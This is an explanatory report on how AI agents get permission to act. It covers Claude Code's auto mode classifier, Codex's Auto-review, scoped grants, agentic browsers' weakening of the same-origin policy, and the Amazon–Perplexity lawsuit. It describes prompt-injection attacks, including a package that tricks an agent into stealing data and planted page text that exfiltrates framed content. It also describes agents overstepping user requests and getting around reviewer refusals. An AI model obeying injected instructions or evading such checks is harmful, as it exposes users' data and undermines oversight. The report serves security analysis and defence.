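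Even if a classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier blocks about 17 of the dangerous actions and about 40 of the harmless ones, so about 40 of its 57 blocks are mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable as long as the agent only has to make another attempt. But a user who reviews the blocked actions and finds most of them harmless may start approving them by habit too.

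Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on invented attacks that Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, had spent two weeks inserting into real coding sessions. Apollo had kept some of the attacks back for the retest, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples.

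### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as an option on 24 March 2026, according to the guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that programmers had to turn it on with a command. From 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), rechecked on 12 November, reported that interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. People who had chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Sessions still start with manual prompts in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

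In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans. The results it had published came only from Claude Code, where users are mostly programmers and earlier versions of a file are usually easy to restore. If an agent emails the wrong person, the user can't undo the mistake that way.

### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic paid for the study of testers and sells the product that did well in it, but it also published the counts from which readers can calculate how little people added. The larger problem is that the paid testers weren't protecting anything of their own. A developer has more reason to stop a command that would erase the company's customer records, so 13.6% is probably too low for people working on their own projects. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes are ordinary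 commands aimed at the wrong target.

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode at the time, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm was overall.

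In its first account of the classifier, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who really did check every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

An independent experiment found people much more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They saw only 18 prompts, each written in plain language, and some of the seven actions were ones a reasonable person might welcome, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

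For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the actions first. It allowed eight and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. Users then approved those seven 46% of the time, so although the model had caught every one, the users were no better protected than if they had been asked about everything. Claude Code's classifier avoids this problem by blocking actions instead of asking about them, but the same risk returns when repeated blocks send the decision back to the user.

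The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. In total, they blocked only 97 of 245 overstepping actions. So having people write their own rules is no easy substitute for a classifier, at least when the rules let them postpone the decision.

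Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI agent security, accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He described a software package whose instructions tell an agent to run a program to download "model files" before running the tests. The program actually steals the user's data. The command looks like part of the user's task, and Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch it. He preferred to limit what an agent can reach, so that a bad decision does less damage.

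### What other makers do

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts from such a limit. It works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in the project and run local commands without asking. It needs approval only to go further, for example to use the network. OpenAI found the same habits that Anthropic had found. A "sizable minority" of its own staff, for example, allowed every command beginning with "python".

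In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second agent answers these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent 720 for review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped for the user after three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overstepping.

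Like Anthropic, OpenAI warns that its reviewer is no guarantee, and OpenAI's own testers misled the reviewer. The two systems differ mainly in what they review and what information they receive, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
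| Sees | The user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's actions and visible comments, and what its tools returned |
| Gives up after | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Then | Asks the user about each action | Stops the agent's current turn |

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Codex's reviewer can check where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and may still reject it despite the user's approval.

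Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Given how often Claude Code's users reject plans, people may pay more attention to plans than to single steps, though a sound plan can still contain a harmful command. Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub's coding agent can save its work to its own branch but can't write directly to a project's main version. A person can then examine a mistake before it affects anyone else.

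### Learning what a user would allow

A classifier applies much the same rules to everybody, but people differ in what they will allow, particularly with their personal data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict how each person would answer permission requests. They showed 205 people in the United States imaginary requests from a personal assistant, such as to pass a passport number to a travel site. For each piece of data, participants could share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always.

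The predictor combines two methods. A language model predicts the person's next decision from their earlier ones and from details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second system finds people who made similar decisions and supplies their choices when its confidence is high enough.

The combined predictor was more accurate than approving every request only when it had some of the person's earlier decisions. People had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so a program that always said yes would have been right 69.3% of the time. The predictor was right 66.9% of the time with no history, 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier tasks, and 85.1% with each person's full history.

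The predictor's 85.1% accuracy is too low for unsupervised use. It wrongly shared 15.2% of the data that people had said they would never share. Wu and colleagues could raise its accuracy to 94.4% by having it answer only when it was very confident, but it then decided just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. It was also least reliable where mistakes matter most. It was right 59.1% of the time for payment details, compared with 100% for hobbies and interests.

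The test left out the "once" answers, in which people had asked the assistant to check again. Those are probably the harder cases, so 85.1% may be too high even for imaginary requests.

People's past answers are also a questionable guide to what they want. When the agent presented unnecessary data as necessary and people believed it, they shared the data 78% of the time. The problem would be worse in a coding agent. If users approve 97% of prompts, a program that approves everything will predict their answers with 97% accuracy but block nothing. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be approving only out of fatigue.

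### Narrower grants

One problem with standing permissions is that they cover too much. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 study participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The researchers built ConLeash, which attaches a boundary to every such grant, so that "always" might mean always within one folder. People can still choose "Always Allow", but doing so exposes less.

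*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), short for "access control for agents", applies the idea to both programs and web pages. To let an agent check a calendar today, a user usually has to give it access to the whole calendar. An agent asked to find time for a meeting might then delete an event to make room. In AC4A, each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. A permission for a whole year includes its months, but permission to read never includes permission to create or delete.

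When the agent tries to do something, AC4A works out which resources the action needs and subtracts those the user has already granted for that kind of action. It allows the action only if nothing is left over. If *N* is the set of resources needed and *H*₁ to *Hₙ* are the sets granted, the condition is

*N* \ (*H*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Hₙ*) = ∅

An agent with permission to read only January fails this test if it tries to read through mid-February, because its permission doesn't include the February days. On a web page, AC4A hides the parts the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page.

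Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this on a flight booking. With permission to read the June calendar, the agent could find free days in that month, but it could not look at July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but needed separate permissions to book flight DL 1847 and to read the credit card. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so neither a persuasive agent nor a prompt injection can bypass them, provided that the user sets the permissions by hand.

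The demonstration shows that the method works on real websites, but not that people would tolerate using it. The user had to make several separate grants for one flight, and AC4A cannot determine which grants are wise. Somebody must also write a description of every site and update it when the site changes. Grants last until the user removes them, so permission to change one event on a date could later let the agent delete another event on the same date. AC4A can currently express a limit such as "purchases under 200 dollars" only by treating those purchases as a separate kind of resource.

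### Refusing by habit and approving by habit

Browser users accepted about 1% of notification prompts in Mozilla's 2019 study, whereas Claude Code's users approve 97% of actions. The rates differ because a site usually requests notifications for its own purposes and visitors lose nothing by refusing, while an agent needs the action to finish the user's own task and refusing holds up the work. But both groups learned to answer without reading the prompt, because the right answer to each kind of prompt was nearly always the same.

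Software could therefore answer most prompts in both cases, but mistakes have very different consequences. Chrome's predictor can only silence a notification request, and the user can reverse that later. A permission classifier lets actions go ahead without the user seeing them, and if one deletes the only copy of something, the user can't undo it, so an error rate that is harmless for notifications may be unacceptable for deletions.

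The two kinds of software also rely on different evidence. Chrome's predictor can use a person's earlier answers because someone who habitually refuses notifications usually doesn't want them. A habit of approving commands is much weaker evidence of what the person wants. Anthropic and OpenAI instead have their classifiers consider what an action would do and whether the user asked for it. This is closer to W3C's test for browser prompts, which weighs how harmful and how reversible a mistake would be. Claude Code applies that test when it lets an agent rewrite a project file without review but sends the deletion of a company's cloud storage to the classifier.

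## 2025–2026: Agents that browse, and the websites they meet

A browsing agent works on strangers' websites, whereas a coding agent mostly works on its user's own files. The browser it uses is often already logged in to the user's email, bank and several shops. Products that combine an agent with a browser are known as agentic browsers, and include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, and Google's Chrome with Gemini.

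Browser rules are designed for a person who reads the pages and presses the buttons. When an agent does both, some of those rules stop protecting the user even though the browser still enforces them.

### Many origins in one context

Browsers separate data by origin under a rule called the same-origin policy. If someone has a malicious page open beside their bank's, the malicious page can't read the balance, even if it embeds the bank's page in a frame. Neither page can read the other unless they explicitly allow it.

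The same-origin policy restricts code, but a person can still read pages from two sites and copy a number from one to the other. Browsers are designed on the assumption that the person has a reason to do so. When an agent takes that person's place and compares two sites, it puts text from both into its context, the single sequence of text from which the model works. The context has no boundary between origins, so anything the agent then types into a form can carry data from one site to another.

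Users often want an agent to carry information from one site to another, for example by copying a flight's arrival time from an email into a hotel's booking form. But prompt injection on a site may influence what the agent carries, because a model can't reliably distinguish instructions from other text in its context. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists embedded frames and user reviews among the places where injected instructions can appear, so even an honest shop's page can contain them.

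In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested how far this weakens the policy. In January and February 2026, they set up test sites on two domains and checked what the agents in seven browsers could read and do across the domains. Franziska Roesner had earlier helped design the permission buttons that an operating system draws itself.

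They completed a data theft on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. The user opened the attacker's page, which contained a frame from another site, and asked for a summary. Text planted on the page caused the agent to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter it in a form that went to the attacker. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the preconditions for such an attack, if an injection succeeded. Some agents could also read passwords that the browser displays as dots.

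This attack works only if a sensitive page lets other sites embed it and its login still works inside a frame, and careful sites prevent both. But an advert in a frame can also attack the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded that in several of these browsers, the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, although the published work includes the theft from Atlas. The researchers warned users most strongly about Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can run its own code inside web pages. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox could do less and were safer. The most restricted agents received only limited information about a page, in a fixed format.

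### Old attacks in a new form

The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar view in January 2026 after attacking several agentic browsers, which it did not name because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. The company's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* compares the results to two attacks that browser makers and site owners spent years learning to stop.

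In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code to run inside someone else's page. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in, and the browser attaches the login automatically. When an agent is browsing, the attacker can plant text instead of code, and the requests the agent makes in response carry the user's logins.

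Trail of Bits sorted the weaknesses by how data moves.

| Movement of data | What happened in a test |
|---|---|
| Outside text enters the conversation | An agent reported that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| Private data enters the conversation | An agent read information from a service where the user had logged in |
| The conversation changes the user's browsing | An agent logged the user in to an attacker's account |
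| Data leaves the conversation | An agent put details from the chat into a web request |

The first of these alone can only mislead the user, but an attacker can combine it with the second and fourth to steal private data. In one test, the researchers sent a direct message to an Instagram user, who then asked the agent for a summary of the page. The agent followed the instructions in the message and gave away the names of the user's contacts.

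### A same-origin rule for agents

Trail of Bits mainly recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation, and the length of that list would determine what the agent could do next.

| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
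| Two or more | None |

If there are two or more origins, nobody can tell which one influenced the agent's output, so the agent is not allowed to send anything. A web search counts as several origins because its results come from many sites.

This rule is easy to check and doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it would rule out much of what people want from a browsing agent. Suppose a customer sends her agent to find a room in Lisbon. Once it has read the first hotel's page, it can't open the second hotel's. She could give it both pages and ask for a comparison, but it couldn't book either room. The rule also wouldn't have fully protected the Instagram user. The planted message and the private data had the same origin, and Trail of Bits notes that an agent able to use Instagram's chat could have sent the names out through it.

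For quicker protection, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This blocks most thefts, but the user has to log in again wherever the agent needs an account. Trail of Bits is less confident in showing users everything the agent reads, because few people would check a long document.

### How Chrome limits an agent

Google chose a looser limit for Chrome. Parker describes a design in which each task has two lists of origins. The agent may read pages from the first list, and may read and act on pages from the second, for example by clicking or typing. If a frame's origin is on neither list, the browser doesn't show the frame's contents to the model. In the Lisbon search, the lists might include the sites of three hotels, but not the site of the customer's bank.

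A separate component decides which origins are relevant to the task, without seeing any web content that could mislead it. The agent can propose a new site but can't add one itself. Since a web address can carry private data, a fixed rule allows the model to write only known public addresses.

Chrome's design permits the comparison that Trail of Bits' rule forbids, but its guarantee is weaker. Data can still pass from any site the agent reads to any site where it may act, so a dishonest hotel whose site is on the list where the agent may act could learn what a rival had offered. The first version tracked only that list. Several weeks after Google published the design, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini and still found the preconditions for an attack.

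A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action before it happens. Like the permission classifier in Claude Code, it doesn't see the web pages. It receives only a description of the proposed action and judges whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, the agent has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. Google Cloud describes both the critic and the origin limits in a later account for business customers.

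Chrome also scans each page for prompt injection while the agent works. Google runs automated attacks against its own agent and offers up to $20,000 to outside researchers who breach the agent's limits. Parker calls prompt injection an open challenge and says these defenses are meant to make attacks difficult and costly, not impossible.

### Steps that go back to the user

Chrome doesn't rely on these checks alone for the most consequential steps. Its agent must get the user's confirmation before it opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, or signs in with a saved password. The model has no access to the password itself. The agent also tries to pause before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, and either asks permission or has the user complete the step.

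The first check compares an address with a list, so it works the same way every time. The purchase check relies partly on a model recognising that a button will place an order. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns users that the agent might buy something without their permission or put the wrong quantity in a shopping cart.

Anthropic's browser agent gives users choices like those in a browser's permission prompt. When it works step by step, the user can allow everything on a website, allow one action, or refuse, according to Anthropic. It still asks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information, and some actions stay blocked whatever the user chooses. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* adds that some websites require approval for every action. Users can also have the model screen its own actions, or turn off both the prompts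 and the automatic checks.

"Allow all for this website" applies to one site, like a browser permission, but it covers much more than a single capability such as location access. On a shop's site, it may let an agent change the delivery address, cancel an order and write a review, except for any steps that always need confirmation.

### What an agent's click proves

All of these confirmations depend on a person answering them. On 12 November 2025, browser makers and others met at W3C's annual conference to discuss how agents vulnerable to prompt injection would affect the web's security (W3C, 2025). The draft minutes, W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), record one participant pointing out that when a site asks for confirmation, the agent can click "yes" itself.

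The same applies to user activation, the browser's record that somebody has just clicked or typed. According to WebKit, the list of qualifying events is short so that certain functions run only after "very distinct end-user actions". The browser can check where a click came from, but not who decided to make it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the most capable agents appear to operate the browser as a person does. If an agent's click reaches the page through the browser's normal input system, the page can use it to open a window or request permission for notifications.

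A person's click was already weak evidence of what they wanted, and a click by their agent is even weaker. Suppose the customer asks for a room, and her agent presses "See offers" on a hotel's page, which then asks to send her notifications. The agent pressed the button to get a list of prices, and notifications played no part in her request or its click. If the agent pressed the button because of text an attacker planted, the click is better evidence of what the attacker wants than of what she wants.

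Agents' clicks could also distort the scores that browsers compute from people's behaviour. If Chrome counts an agent's clicks and typing as the user's, a site the agent visits every day would build up a high engagement score and could keep its permission to send notifications, even if the user never looks at the site.

The minutes of the W3C session record no decision on whether an agent's click should count as a person's, or on whether an agent may answer a permission prompt, but they include two relevant proposals. One was to treat the agent as separate from the browser, so that the browser could apply fixed rules to it. A browser that could identify the agent's clicks could block them from triggering a permission prompt. The other was to have the user grant access to particular services, such as an email account, at the start of a task, while the agent stayed logged out of everything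 else.

Asking the person every time is a poor alternative. One participant called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with keeping humans involved. Another raised the idea of a signal that lets a page tell the agent to fetch its user, but expected sites to abuse it to get attention.

### Requests that call no function

A browser controls only the requests that go through its named functions, a larger gap that would remain even if it could reliably tell people's clicks from agents'. Chromium has separate code for each type of permission, including notifications, and looks up the user's stored answer for the site.

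An agent can give a site much the same things without the page calling any of those functions.

| What the site gets | Through the browser | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's location | The page calls the location function, and the browser checks the permission | The agent types the user's address into a form |
| A way to contact the user later | The page requests permission to send notifications | The agent enters an email address and leaves the newsletter box ticked |
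| Money | The page calls the payment function, and the browser shows its own dialog | The agent enters a card number in the page's form |

Browsers didn't ask for permission before a form was filled in, because the person typing decided what to enter. When an agent fills in the form, nobody makes that decision unless the agent does or asks the user. Google tells users that Gemini may use their personal information to complete a task and may share it with the sites it visits. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, an agent worked out a user's location from personalised search results, so the attacker didn't need the browser's location permission.

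A site can also make requests that no designer anticipated, so no list of functions can cover them all. A hotel might ask guests to enter a passport number to see members' prices, or to forward an airline's confirmation email to prove their dates. An agent has to judge each request from its wording, the user's task and what it knows about the hotel.

The agent also can't just ignore whatever the site's owner wants it to notice. In the W3C session, one participant imagined an agent planning a trip. The user might want it to consider an advert for a discounted flight but not one claiming that the computer has a virus. Both adverts may come from origins unrelated to the task, so a browser that hides unrelated frames would hide the discount too.

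Participants disagreed about how much ordinary persuasion matters. One argued that a shop could push an agent towards a slightly more expensive product without breaking any limit on which sites it may use or how much it may spend. Different people are persuaded by different things, but millions of users may share the same agent, so a shop could profit repeatedly from a single trick that works on it. Another participant replied that a shop selling an agent an overpriced sweater is less frightening than one reading the user's email. That is a good reason to stop data theft first with fixed rules, but those rules don't prevent overpriced sales, and the losses could add up to a great deal over millions of purchases.

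Sites could help by marking which parts of a page are sensitive or untrustworthy, but their interests often differ from the user's. A participant who worked on publishers' websites said a publisher that didn't want agents on its site would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its adverts as trusted. The same participant asked why a site wouldn't charge agents different prices. Another suggested that a shop might hide a "safe" button on the page that charges agents more. An agent that serves people with disabilities might have to ignore a "sensitive" label to do its job.

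### Whether a site may refuse an agent

Sites can protect their interests more simply by keeping agents out. Amazon has tried to do this since 2025, and its lawsuit against Perplexity is the leading American case on whether it can.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Browsers normally identify themselves to sites with a short line of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity declined to send a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that shopping agents operate openly so that it could monitor them and restrict harmful conduct. It sued four days later (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon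 Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and on a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court provisionally barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court found that an agent may break the law by accessing a site that forbids it to, even with the user's permission.

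On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to agents. The court's reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court held that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

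The ruling covers only the two hacking laws and the evidence so far, and the court said it was not creating a legal regime for agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or whose maker's servers contact the site directly. The court also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the whole court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

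Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

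#### The site's argument

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself, seems to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the store. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

Sellers have reasons to know when software is placing an order. Google acknowledges that agents sometimes buy things by mistake, and the seller may have to handle the returns. Site owners also need to be able to exclude attackers. News publishers also have an interest in the outcome, and their trade group, News/Media Alliance (2026), filed a brief supporting Amazon.

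#### The user's argument

Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, a customer who may shop on Amazon may use an agent to do so. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal law against competing technology that people choose to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). Mozilla joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. As a browser maker, Mozilla has a stake in the principle that the user, not the company that wrote the software, is visiting the site.

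Perplexity also says Amazon is worried less about security than about shoppers who no longer see its adverts. Amazon disputes this and says its concern is a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price.

#### Identification and refusal

Requiring agents to identify themselves makes it easy for websites to refuse them. Amazon already lists two of OpenAI's bots in a file that tells bots to stay away. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding, so it works only on bots that identify themselves and comply. A site that can recognise an agent can also charge it more, as the W3C participant suggested. W3C's principle that a user agent serves its user doesn't require an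 agent to expose its user to higher prices.

Amazon's case for requiring agents to identify themselves is strongest when an agent logs in and places orders, because a mistake then harms the seller, and much weaker when an agent only reads public prices. A rule requiring disclosure at checkout would meet many of a seller's practical needs without letting the seller block agents from its public pages. The rule would not satisfy Amazon, which wants to decide whether to allow agents at all.

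Contract law may give Amazon that power. But Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's account, warned that if sites put more such conditions in their terms, people could face legal risk for ordinary browsing unless they checked the rules of every site they visited. He also thought the law had some reason to respect a site owner's clearly stated wishes, and expected no easy answer.

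For now, the appeals court's reasoning favours agents that work through the user's own computer. A prompt-injected agent can also do the most damage there, because the user is already logged in to so many sites. Trail of Bits' separate browser could run on the same computer, keeping the legal advantage without exposing those existing logins, if users are willing to log in again.
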